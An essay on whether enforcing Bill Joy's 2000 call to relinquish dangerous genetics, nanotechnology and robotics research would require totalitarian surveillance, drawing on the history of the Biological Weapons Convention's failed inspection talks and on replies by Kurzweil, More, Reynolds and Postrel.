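# The objection that enforcing technological relinquishment would require totalitarian surveillance

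## What did the relinquishment proposal of 2000 ask for?

Some opponents of technological relinquishment argue that nobody could enforce a ban on a dangerous line of research without watching whole populations so closely that political freedom would end. Critics raised this objection in 2000 against Bill Joy, an American computer scientist who had proposed that humanity give up certain work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Others have since raised it against proposals to halt the development of artificial intelligence.

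Joy was an industry insider who had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, cofounded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and become its chief scientist in 1998, according to a profile by Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in Wired magazine in April 2000, made him the public face of the issue. It named a danger in each of three fields, which he shortened to GNR. Genetic engineering might allow someone to make a new plague, through malice or by accident. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, might yield tiny machines that copy themselves and crowd out living things. Robotics might produce machines that are more intelligent than people and can build their own successors, and humans might lose out to them. All three dangers involve self-replication, which can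 turn one organism or machine into many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

Joy considered defensive shields against these technologies and rejected them as unworkable or as dangerous in themselves. He thought the only remaining option was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The second half of this definition drew most of the criticism. Governments routinely limit technologies by controlling products, as when they license drugs or ban the sale of some pesticides, but they mostly leave the underlying research alone. Joy wanted to intervene earlier and limit the research itself, because he thought that nobody could recall a dangerous idea after its release.

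Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He linked that decision to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The model fits his proposal only in part, because in those cases states gave up their own weapons programmes, whereas Joy was asking companies, universities and individuals to give up work that most of them were doing for peaceful reasons and often for profit.

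### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe what he saw as new about the danger. He expected that the GNR technologies would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. A country that wants an atomic bomb, by contrast, has to mine and refine uranium or make plutonium, which requires a large industrial plant. The material is a chokepoint, a scarce input that the whole activity depends on, so anyone who monitors it can detect the activity or stop it. Ideas have no such chokepoint, because anyone who has a design can easily copy it and send it to others.

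Joy had made the same contrast a few months earlier, in a talk of October 1999 that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences printed the following spring. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) called it a "great advantage" of the older weapons that they often required either large-scale activities such as uranium processing or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. The new technologies would be small and portable, which made them much harder to control "and, therefore, more dangerous". The "therefore" matters for what followed because Joy was inferring the danger, at least in part, from the difficulty of control.

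Joy's best concrete example came later. By October 2005 scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which killed some 50 million people, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had put its full genome on the web. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, objected to the publication in the New York Times. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster of machine intelligence, had been Joy's leading opponent on relinquishment. They argued, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *kurzweil and joy cal* (2005), that it would be easier to make and release the virus from its genetic data than to build and detonate an atomic bomb from its design, since the virus requires no plutonium or enriched uranium. Joy later told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, about an article in Science according to which the 1918 flu was too dangerous to send by courier, so a laboratory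 that wanted to study it should reconstruct it. A rule about shipping physical samples protects very little if anyone can download the sequence.

The example does not quite show that knowledge alone is enough. Kurzweil and Joy called synthesis of the virus from scratch "difficult, but far from impossible", and the difficult part requires a laboratory, equipment, supplies and trained people. Joy had conceded to Walker in 2000, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that genetics still depended on laboratory experiments, although he expected the barrier to entry to fall and finally vanish as biologists came to do their engineering by computation. Knowledge-enabled mass destruction was therefore a forecast about where these fields were heading, and the weakest part of the forecast was the step from a design to a physical object. Joy tended to assert that step; he told an interviewer that people with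 vastly more powerful personal computers would be able to manufacture whatever they could design, but did not say how. The gap matters for the argument about surveillance because inspectors could monitor any machine or material that a would-be attacker still has to buy.

The ease of copying that Joy feared in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was already present, to a lesser degree, in the weapons whose abandonment he held up as a success. By his account, the United States gave up biological weapons because they would take an enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to duplicate. He also wrote that chemical and biological programmes had only "tended" to be large, and that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information "at least for a time".

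### Why policing became the central difficulty

In Salon's interview *Killjoy* (April 2000), Joy listed seven ways in which the new technologies differed from nuclear technology and said that each made regulation harder. Progress was very fast. Self-replication let a single person have a wide effect. A release into the environment was probably irreversible. The work was commercial and worth a great deal of money. Access was "democratic", because a designer needed only a good personal computer, whereas few people would ever own a uranium or plutonium refinery. The technologies blurred the line between machines and life, and their results were hard to predict.

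Some of these differences affect what police would have to do. Because of replication and irreversibility, even one failure may be too many, so a ban that catches most offenders is of limited comfort. Cheap access increases the number of possible offenders. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release a deadly organism if given the means. The expected number of such people is 0.001 among ten thousand laboratory staff and 100 among a billion owners of a sufficiently powerful computer. Policing a billion people with no tolerance for failure is a different task from inspecting a few dozen enrichment plants.

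Joy told Salon that many companies might come to have technology in their laboratories capable of disaster, and that managing them would probably be difficult but "not inconceivable". Managing every person in the world with such technology would be another matter, so he said society must never let things get that far. It would have to restrict people's actions, the information itself, or the tools in advance. He did not choose among these, though the choice greatly affects how much surveillance is needed. A restriction on tools can work through the firms that make and sell them, while a restriction on information has to reach anyone who might hold a copy, which can be stored as easily as any other file.

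Commerce adds a further complication, because corporations were developing the GNR technologies almost exclusively for the market, whereas the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century came largely out of government laboratories. The GNR technologies were also dual-use, meaning that the same methods served legitimate and dangerous purposes. A company working on a vaccine and a group working on a weapon might own the same equipment and study the same virus, so an inspector could not tell them apart just by seeing the work. Looking for bad people would not help much either, because there may be no suspect until after an accident. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac out of a James Bond film than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that no one had foreseen, which policing could not so readily deal with.

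The danger seemed new because mass destruction might require only knowledge, but this also made relinquishment hard to enforce. If mass destruction still required refined uranium, Joy would have had less reason to restrict knowledge, and existing methods of arms control might have worked. His case for restriction was most urgent if knowledge alone was enough, but inspectors would then have almost nothing to examine except people and what they knew. A defender of relinquishment who emphasizes how accessible the threat is therefore also emphasizes how far policing would have to reach to contain it. Joy acknowledged that verification would require giving up some privacy and freedom of action.

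### How much to give up, and who would be watched

How serious the surveillance problem is depends first on how much one proposes to relinquish. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, took Joy to be recommending the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research. He rejected that in favour of "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous capabilities or designs while the wider field continues. Broad relinquishment would stop nanotechnology altogether, but the fine-grained kind would let it continue under a guideline that Kurzweil cited from the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Under the guideline, researchers would not build physical entities able to replicate in a natural environment. Kurzweil also favoured a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for copying. In a design by Ralph Merkle,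 replicators would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server. This would allow replication to be controlled at the server, although Kurzweil admitted that the approach is impossible in ordinary biology.

The evidence is mixed on whether Joy wanted to give up whole fields or only parts of them. *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (Jackson, 2000) quotes him as saying in May 2000, "I won't work on nanotechnology", which rejects an entire field, though only for himself. But his Wired essay is more qualified. In it he wrote of "certain" knowledge, thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, and said his main worry about genetic engineering was an artificial plague. By 2005 he was plainly proposing something narrower. In an op-ed excerpted on the mailing list Politech, he and Kurzweil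 suggested that scientists publish particular findings about the 1918 virus, such as a mutation that may help to explain its virulence, without disclosing the complete genetic recipe. The fairest reading is probably that Joy never settled the scope of his proposal in 2000, and that his critics answered the broadest version of it. A narrow ban would restrict science less, but it is not automatically easier to police, since inspectors have to look inside a permitted activity for the forbidden part.

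Policing a restriction involves both verification, which is gathering evidence that parties are keeping to it, and enforcement, which is acting to prevent, stop or punish violations. An inspector who compares a vaccine plant's records with the contents of its tanks is verifying, and a court that closes the plant is enforcing. Joy wrote that enforcement would require a verification regime, but he didn't say who would impose penalties or what the penalties would be. When he spoke to Huang six years later, he leaned towards insurance, reasoning that if companies had to pay for the risk of catastrophe, the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. That form of enforcement would need rather few police, at least where the offender is a company that buys insurance.

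Surveillance would be used mainly to verify compliance, and its scope can vary enormously. Targeted monitoring means watching a limited set of sites, materials, machines or people because of their link to the restricted activity, as when inspectors count the fuel at an enrichment plant. Mass surveillance means watching a general population without a prior reason to suspect or single out those watched. Kurzweil described an example in 2000, when he wrote that intelligence agencies were already using automated word-spotting on a substantial flow of telephone conversations. The two differ in the reason for watching. Ten thousand workers at nuclear plants are still a targeted group, because each of them works with the material in question. But if the means of mass destruction were a file and a home computer, nearly everyone would have a link to the restricted activity, and targeted monitoring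 would become mass surveillance even if no one had decided that it should.

Mass surveillance is also distinct from tyranny. Authoritarian rule escapes effective political check, while totalitarian rule also seeks control over most of social and private life. A president who shuts gene laboratories by decree and ignores the courts is authoritarian. If he also decides what families may read and whom they may meet, and expects neighbours to inform on one another, his rule is becoming totalitarian. An elected government that scans everybody's messages under the supervision of judges is so far neither. Critics did not always distinguish these terms. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an early reply from transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, warned of "authoritarian control" that would fail to achieve its purpose,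 and elsewhere of a "frightening dystopia". The further argument that relinquishment would lead to totalitarianism usually relies on the claim that the thing to be controlled is knowledge.

If anyone with a computer can hold the knowledge needed for mass destruction, a government would have to watch everyone to enforce relinquishment, including what they read, compute and tell one another. No state could hold that much power over private life without becoming totalitarian, so enforcement would itself be a catastrophe.

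## How much surveillance did the proposal itself concede?

Joy expected part of this objection. Towards the end of his Wired essay, he spent five paragraphs on how to verify that people were complying with relinquishment, and called this a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". He accepted that verification would require inspection on a scale never tried before, that inspection would extend to computers, and that people would lose some privacy. He said much less about who would hold the powers this required.

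Joy reasoned that verifying relinquishment is as difficult as telling relinquished work from legitimate work. He thought nuclear weapons had therefore been the easier case in 1945. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate then, radioactivity was easy to measure, and governments could keep weapons research inside national laboratories such as Los Alamos. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics offered none of these advantages, and Joy could hardly imagine governments confining commercial work in these fields to their own laboratories.

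The rule leaves out the number of places that inspectors have to check. Suppose they wrongly suspect one legitimate laboratory in a hundred. They will raise about one false alarm among 100 laboratories and about 200 among 20,000. Somebody has to settle each one by going through notebooks, freezers and correspondence. A government could reduce this work by banning more. If nobody may handle a certain virus, an inspector only has to find it, not work out what it is for, but vaccine research on the virus then stops too.

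Joy wrote that enforcement would need a regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", because companies would be pursuing these technologies so widely. He expected it to conflict with individual privacy and with companies' desire to keep information proprietary. He also predicted strong resistance to "this loss of privacy and freedom of action", which takes the loss itself for granted. It is less clear how large a loss he meant. Inspecting several thousand companies would take some privacy from their staff and some freedom from their researchers, but everyone else might notice nothing.

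Joy's most open-ended concession was that verification would have to occur "in cyberspace as well as at physical facilities". He did not explain what that involved. It could mean targeted monitoring, in which inspectors read the design files of a nanotechnology company whose laboratory they are already visiting, or mass surveillance, in which an agency searches networks and private computers for forbidden designs. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction suggests the wider search. But he had told Salon that society must act before everyone held such technology, so he probably hoped that the narrower kind would be enough.

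### Remedies and omissions

Joy's main remedy was transparency, meaning that outsiders should be able to see enough of the work to know what it was. Companies would resist because their secrets are worth money, so he suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property. He told Salon that a company studying a dangerous virus to find a cure might receive an unpublished patent, whereas an inventor normally has to publish an invention to get a temporary monopoly on it. He immediately doubted the idea, because he did not know how anyone could enforce a largely secret patent and it reminded him of trials in which the accused never learn the charge. Even if the idea worked, it would protect only companies, and Joy offered no comparable safeguard to the individuals whose privacy he expected verification to reduce.

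Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations "even at high personal cost", though he proposed no legal protection for those who did. His proposal answered an appeal by the Manhattan Project physicist Hans Bethe for scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Whistleblowing needs little state surveillance, because a scientist's colleagues already know roughly what goes on in the laboratory. But a person working alone has no colleagues to report him. Whistleblowing would also do little to stop an ordinary business venture from going wrong, which Joy told Walker was his greater worry, because the people involved may see nothing to report.

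The proposal's largest gap concerns authority. When Salon asked whether an international body or scientists would control the technology, Joy replied with his list of ways the problem was harder than the nuclear one. He admitted to Walker that the institutions did not exist and society would have to develop them. He did not say whether inspectors could arrive unannounced, copy files or question employees, whether they would need a warrant, or what would happen to a company or country caught breaking the rules. He knew that penalties could be contentious. In recounting the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, he repeated a historian's suggestion that the sanctions later added to the plan had doomed it.

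Without these details, readers cannot tell from the essay how free a society under relinquishment would be. Democratic governments are used to inspectorates that answer to a parliament and need a judge's permission to enter a laboratory, but not to ones that can search anyone's computer at will. Joy's later proposals, to withhold the 1918 virus's genome and to make companies insure against catastrophe, mostly avoided this difficulty rather than solving it.

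### A model without inspectors

Joy's model was the verification regime for biological weapons, which did not exist. An early response, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (March 2000), praised the essay but remarked that such a regime "does not seem to be very practical". It gave no reason, but there is a good one in a talk on the Biological Weapons Convention that Joy cited in his notes. In that talk, *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1999) described a treaty with no organisation, budget, inspections or sanctions. Its members had only promised not to make or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them.

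Joy may have been thinking of the negotiations then under way in Geneva to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, or of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose roughly 200 inspectors had by then made some 350 inspections, according to Meselson. In either case, he was asking for an unprecedented expansion of a kind of inspection system that governments had not yet managed to set up for biology.

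The American renunciation that Joy called a "shining example" had not depended on inspectors either. A government that has decided its own weapons make it less safe, as President Nixon's had, has little need for policing. Nixon announced the renunciation in November 1969, after a review of a programme that had grown large during the Second World War. According to Meselson, its research centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had some 250 buildings and about 3,400 employees by the end of that war.

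The renunciation also failed to convince the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Former officials of the Soviet programme later said they had believed it was a hoax to hide a secret American programme. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and continued its own work, much of it under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In the early 1980s it built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan with ten 20,000-litre fermentors, machinery for drying and milling anthrax, equipment for filling bombs and underground stores for the filled munitions. The plant was meant to allow production to begin at short notice. Its former director said it made test runs but never a stockpile.

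The treaty was easy to evade because no inspector had a right to visit. At Stepnogorsk, the fermentors alone would have proved little to an inspector, since fermentors also have civilian uses. The United States had built a plant in Indiana in 1944 to produce anthrax bombs and, some years after the war, leased it to an antibiotics company. Machines for filling bombs would have been much harder to explain, so inspectors with access to the whole plant would probably have learned something.

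A treaty member that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed nearly 70 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that offensive work had gone on there, yet Russian delegates later repeated the meat story in the Geneva talks, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004). In its formal declaration of 1992, Russia dated the mass-production work at Sverdlovsk to between the mid-1960s and 1975, the year the treaty came into force and four years before the accident.

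The best-known violator of Joy's model treaty was therefore a government that already watched its own citizens closely. More surveillance inside the Soviet Union would not have exposed the programme, because the state doing the watching was also running the programme. Other countries needed access to particular sites and did not get it. American, British and Russian officials agreed in principle during the 1990s to visit one another's military biological facilities, but by 1999 the arrangement had broken down and the sites at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Kirov remained closed to foreigners.

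### Why the inspection protocol failed

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, says the attempt to add inspections to the treaty began in 1991. The United States blocked negotiations that year because it believed no international body could verify compliance. It agreed only to a study by scientific experts, which produced vague results. The Clinton administration shared the doubt but thought greater openness might still deter violators. In 1994 the treaty's members assigned a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group to write a protocol, and it began work the next year.

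By March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Toth, had reduced a much longer draft to a 218-page compromise. Under its targeted monitoring, states would declare certain biological facilities, inspectors would visit a random selection of them, and any member could ask for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft and said that no amendment could save it. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the State Department's text of his speech, argues in detail that inspectors could detect little. Only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are recognisable because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. States can declare all of them, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. In biology, by contrast, a government could turn almost any sizeable facility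 to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant facilities in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said that it kept changing. Inspectors would see a random sample of an almost arbitrary list, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

He added that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information. If they were right, the usual view that verification trades privacy for safety is too hopeful for biology, because a country could open every laboratory to inspectors and still not know whether its neighbours were complying.

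Mahley's other main objection was that inspections could expose trade secrets. A visitor could work out the size of a drug company's market and its likely profits from the capacity of its plant, and could learn what made its production efficient from the arrangement of the equipment. The draft allowed companies to shield such things, but Mahley thought that inspectors might still infer them, and that a company that shielded a great deal would invite suspicion. A competitor or an unfriendly government could then make a false accusation, and the company might suffer commercial damage even if it refuted the charge. Joy had predicted this conflict between verification and proprietary information the year before. He hoped to settle it with a new protection for intellectual property, but nobody in Geneva had found one.

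Mahley was not a neutral judge, since by his own account the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described, and so had the most secrets to protect. At a press conference the same day, transcribed in USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he denied that lobbying by the drug industry had decided the matter. He also conceded that investigations of places under particular suspicion might have some value, though not within this protocol. The alternatives he mentioned included codes of ethics, which Joy had also proposed.

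About fifty states, nearly all of those taking part, had supported concluding the negotiations, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Some diplomats suspected others of endorsing the text to get easy credit because they expected the United States to reject it. At a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection, a witness named Leonard argued that the protocol was imperfect but would make the United States safer (USINFO, 2001).

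Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without Mahley's speech. Russia wanted the protocol to set quantities of dangerous agents below which a facility would count as compliant, which would have given a hidden programme legal cover. It also opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks and wanted to exclude evidence from defectors. Iran and several other countries demanded an end to export controls on biological equipment. Ward had served on the American side, so his wish to spread the blame is unsurprising, but the proposals he describes are specific and he cites the working papers.

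His technical argument matters more for relinquishment. Equipment that fits in a single room could make a few kilograms of an agent, enough to kill or sicken many thousands of people, and nearly all of that equipment is dual-use. A state does not need a stockpile, because it can keep starter cultures and take over a legitimate factory when it wants a weapon. The treaty's central prohibition therefore depends on the purpose of the work. By Joy's rule this is close to the worst possible case, since forbidden and permitted work may look identical until the last few days.

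Inspectors cannot tell what buildings and tanks are for just by looking at them. They have to learn that from orders, messages and the testimony of people who were there, which is presumably why Russia did not want to hear from defectors. Joy's whistleblowers therefore look like a better idea than his inspectors. But a government that could not count on whistleblowers would be tempted to read the messages itself, and would then be watching people more than facilities.

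The failure in Geneva is limited evidence about Joy's proposal, because Mahley and Ward were judging occasional visits by an international organisation to countries that might want to deceive it. A government can license laboratories on its own territory, audit them every year and prosecute their directors. Joy needed both international inspections and domestic enforcement, because one country's ban does nothing about a laboratory in another.

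### The treaty's verification talks since 2001

In November 2001 John Bolton, who led the American delegation at the treaty's next review conference, declared the protocol dead and offered nine voluntary measures instead, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty.

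American policy seemed to shift in September 2025, when President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to spend less time on the proposal's details and use the opening. The proposal had few details, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) pointed out that Trump had given the subject less than two minutes and said little of substance. The system would be targeted monitoring if it compared the declarations of known laboratories, but mass surveillance if it searched the public's communications for signs of weapons work.

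The working group has moved slowly. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, and when its ninth session closed on 21 August 2026, delegates were still settling the wording on what future discussions of verification might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that they had agreed on most of the draft but had only five working days left, in December, before the group's mandate expires. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the process risked "imploding".

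More than half a century after governments agreed the treaty, it still has no inspectors. Yet biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared, and CBW Events (2026) gives the treaty much of the credit. This is some evidence that a prohibition can hold reasonably well with very little surveillance, although other causes probably contributed. Meselson observed that people have generally shunned disease and poison as weapons, even in bitter wars and long after the means to make them became available. Governments also fear reprisals and damage to their reputations, which may matter much less to the lone individuals Joy had in mind.

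## What did its transhumanist and libertarian critics charge?

Wired gave about ten pages of its July 2000 issue to replies to Joy's essay from 85 readers, and a mailing-list message titled *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) expressed disappointment that most were favourable. The main attacks came from transhumanists and libertarians, who agreed that relinquishment was a bad idea but gave different accounts of what would happen if governments tried to enforce it.

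Some critics argued that enforcement would fail because people would carry on the work in secret. Others argued that it would be tyrannical, and a few argued both. The difference matters because someone who feared extinction enough might accept tyranny to get an effective ban, but nobody has a reason to accept it for a ban that fails.

Suppose surveillance could be scored from 0 to 100, that a society stops being free at 60, and that no government can get beyond 80. A ban that needs a score of 40 is compatible with freedom. One that needs 70 would work only under a tyranny. One that needs 95 would fail, and a government that did its utmost to enforce it would reach 80, abolishing freedom without stopping the technology.

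One of the earliest reactions to Joy's essay concerned how other people would use it. On 15 March 2000 Peter Trei, writing from an RSA Security address, sent a message titled *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* to two mailing lists on cryptography and privacy. Trei (2000) told subscribers that Joy was "not a nut" and that they should take him seriously. He also predicted that the essay would be "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter central control, and that they would cite it to argue for limits on privacy and anonymity. Declan McCullagh (2000) forwarded the message to the Politech list the same day.

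Cryptographers had reason to be alert, because Americans were then arguing over a "trap door" that would let the police read encrypted messages, and soon also over Carnivore, an FBI system for monitoring e-mail. Trei's prediction could come true even if nobody ever tried to enforce relinquishment, since a government could quote Joy's fears in support of a wiretapping bill without restricting any laboratory. But the prediction was one subscriber's opinion, and he named nobody who was planning to use the essay this way. He also did not mention his best evidence, that Joy himself had accepted a loss of privacy.

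### The charge that enforcement would fail

Max More, a philosopher writing for the Extropy Institute on 7 May 2000, attacked relinquishment as unworkable and unethical. Joy had written about what might follow "if we could agree, as a species". More replied that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered enormous benefits and military power. He pointed out that governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, since fewer than ten states had nuclear weapons in 2000, but it shows that some determined parties will stay outside a ban.

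More believed that a partial ban would be worse than none. If only responsible people stopped, hateful or power-hungry people would have the most powerful tools, and nobody else would know enough to resist them. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up the work and develop defences. But he accepted voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment where researchers had a safer technical route to the same end.

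More also objected on ethical grounds. He believed that the technologies could cure many diseases and perhaps ageing itself, so holding them back would lead to preventable deaths. He added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he thought survival was not enough without the free pursuit of knowledge and progress. These objections would apply even if a ban could be enforced without surveillance.

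In October 2000 Kurzweil put the point about irresponsible developers more sharply, writing that if society abandoned broad areas of technology, the work would continue underground, free of ethics and regulation, and "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He repeated this in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange in Technology Review with Michael Dertouzos of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science. Both men rejected relinquishment, although Dertouzos's reason was that people are bad at predicting where technology will go. Both also wanted law enforcement to use computer-assisted surveillance against the misuse of new technology, so neither opposed surveillance as such.

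Kurzweil's argument that a ban would drive development underground is hard to reconcile with his account of how technology advances. He described nanotechnology as the work of "myriad projects" with many different goals, all part of a general trend towards smaller devices. If so, a few terrorists would find it hard to make much progress after the legal projects closed, because they would have no new publications to read and few trained people to recruit. They might still finish something nearly complete when the ban began.

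Reynolds and Kopel (2000), in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, drew a historical case against outlawing nanotechnology from a book by Ed Regis on biological warfare. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, and Dave Kopel of the Independence Institute were writing for National Review Online in July 2000. By their account, both superpowers gave biological weapons a low priority until they agreed to ban them. The Soviet Union then drastically increased its efforts, because it could now gain a decisive advantage over the Americans, who were likely to keep the agreement. Reynolds and Kopel inferred that outlawing nanotechnology would give outlaws an extra incentive to develop it, which they could do on small budgets and in places that are hard to spot.

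This explanation of the Soviet motive is doubtful, because officials who thought the American renunciation was a hoax can't have expected to be the only ones with the weapons. The violator was also a superpower with huge factories, so we can learn little from its case about what a small group could do in secret. Reynolds and Kopel acknowledged that nobody ever used the weapons in these stockpiles, and they followed Regis in crediting political and cultural restraints.

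Reynolds had argued elsewhere that banning or limiting research might lengthen "the window of vulnerability". In an article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of nanotech relinquishment*, he accepted that dangerous uses might have the advantage while nanotechnology was young, but expected that a mature technology could contain them. His argument holds only if the limits delay protective work at least as much as they delay dangerous work.

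Reynolds's fullest treatment came three years later in a law journal article, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He thought the basic ideas of nanotechnology were already too widely known to suppress, so a government could ban only research and development. To have any chance of success, the ban would have to be "comprehensive and draconian". Even then, he expected it to fail because of four problems he called definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection.

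A government has no good way to define what to prohibit. If it bans only assemblers, the tiny devices that would build things molecule by molecule, researchers can legally do nearly all the preparatory work and finish it in secret. A ban on everything that might lead to an assembler would also cover precision chip-making and much of biotechnology.

Concealment was easy because the field's main tools were computers and two kinds of microscope that can image and move individual atoms. The microscopes were inexpensive, and laboratories often built their own. Investigators would find no unusual chemicals and no enrichment plant, as they might with nuclear weapons. Reynolds expected telltale equipment to appear as the field matured, but by then it would be too late for a ban. He concluded that a ban was likely to work only if it covered a broad range of neighbouring fields and put all work in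 them under "in-depth surveillance and regulation". Officials would also have to approve any research close to the prohibited area, and this bureaucracy would slow legitimate scientists while mostly missing the illicit ones.

For Reynolds, the biggest problem was that a ban would have to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999 per cent of nanotechnology research but the rest belonged to rogue states, he thought it would probably do as much harm as no ban at all, and those states would have a monopoly on the technology. Such a ban would leave one project out of 100,000, and whether that one is as dangerous as all 100,000 depends on how far it can get alone. Reynolds gave a reason to think it might not get far when he noted that "grey goo", in which self-copying robots consume the living world, had turned out to be virtually impossible to cause by accident and quite difficult to cause on purpose.

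In his article he is often severe about the harms of a ban, but he does not claim that relinquishment would lead to totalitarian rule. The surveillance he described, however intrusive, would be targeted at people who worked in nanotechnology and related fields. He expected it to be unpopular. He mentioned constitutional objections only in a footnote and did not pursue them, although an American lawyer who wanted to show that a ban was tyrannical might have started with them.

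### The charge that enforcement would be tyrannical

Beliefnet's *Bill Joy Killjoy* (April 2000) applauds Joy for drawing attention to lethal biological agents and accepts that global controls could work in principle. But it warns that making them work "may entail massive intrusions on privacy and civil liberty" and could turn the world into a police state. The commentator expected threats of this kind to make the old trade-off between freedom and security grimmer.

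Kurzweil's version went further because he thought the dangerous parts of technology were inseparable from the rest. In his October 2000 article he quoted a passage arguing that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can discard the bad parts and keep the good ones. Progress in medicine, for instance, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computer science. Kurzweil then revealed that the passage was by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had wanted to give up modern technology altogether. He rejected Kaczynski's conclusion and his violence but agreed that the good and bad parts could not be separated.

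If Kurzweil and Kaczynski were right about this, a government trying to eliminate the danger would have to stop progress almost everywhere. Kurzweil drew that conclusion in a debate with Joy at Carnegie Mellon University. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Gelerntner, Joy face off* reproduces the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's account, in which he says that preventing the apocalypse Joy feared would basically mean stopping "all technological development". The newspaper added, in its own paraphrase, that this would likely require militaristic state control.

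In The Singularity Is Near (2005), Kurzweil argued that avoiding the dangers would mean giving up essentially all technical development, and that only a totalitarian government like the one in Aldous Huxley's Brave New World could enforce this. He doubted that even a worldwide totalitarian system would succeed, because underground work would continue and would favour destructive uses. The comparison fits in that Huxley's rulers suppress science for the sake of stability, but they keep order mainly by conditioning people from birth and giving them a pleasant drug, so the novel illustrates a world without research better than it illustrates the surveillance needed to get there.

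In the Brave New World passage, Kurzweil argued that stopping all technological development would require a totalitarian state. He acknowledged that Joy did not propose stopping everything. In 2000 he had written that he and Joy agreed technology "will and should progress" and differed only about which parts to give up. He attributed to Joy a narrower plan, to abandon broad fields such as nanotechnology, and objected mainly that it was economically ruinous and would drive the work underground to the least responsible people. Citing the Brave New World passage as his verdict on Joy's plan therefore conflates two arguments.

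Kurzweil also supported some restrictions on knowledge. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* criticised the book for opposing secretive government programmes to control AI, when in the same year he and Joy had objected to publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The reviewer added that democratic countries already manage dangerous technologies through collectively agreed regulations. Kurzweil could answer that withholding one genome is the fine-grained relinquishment he had always favoured, but this would concede that society can restrict some dangerous knowledge without a totalitarian government.

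### The charge that it would be both

Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of the libertarian magazine Reason, argued from Joy's own premises that enforcing relinquishment would require surveillance. In *Joy, to the World* (June 2000), she quoted his call for a verification regime "on an unprecedented scale" and asked how large it would have to be. Joy had said that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, and Postrel added that many people would have strong motives to break a ban. Governments would want weapons, China and India would want material plenty, and some rich eccentrics would pay almost anything to live forever or cure someone they loved.

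The inspectors would therefore face six billion potential developers, whereas there were only a few dozen atomic physicists in the 1930s. Postrel concluded that the inspectors would have to regularly visit "every garage, every basement, every bathroom" and every remote cabin on Earth, and keep them all under constant surveillance between visits. She called Joy's prescriptions "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian".

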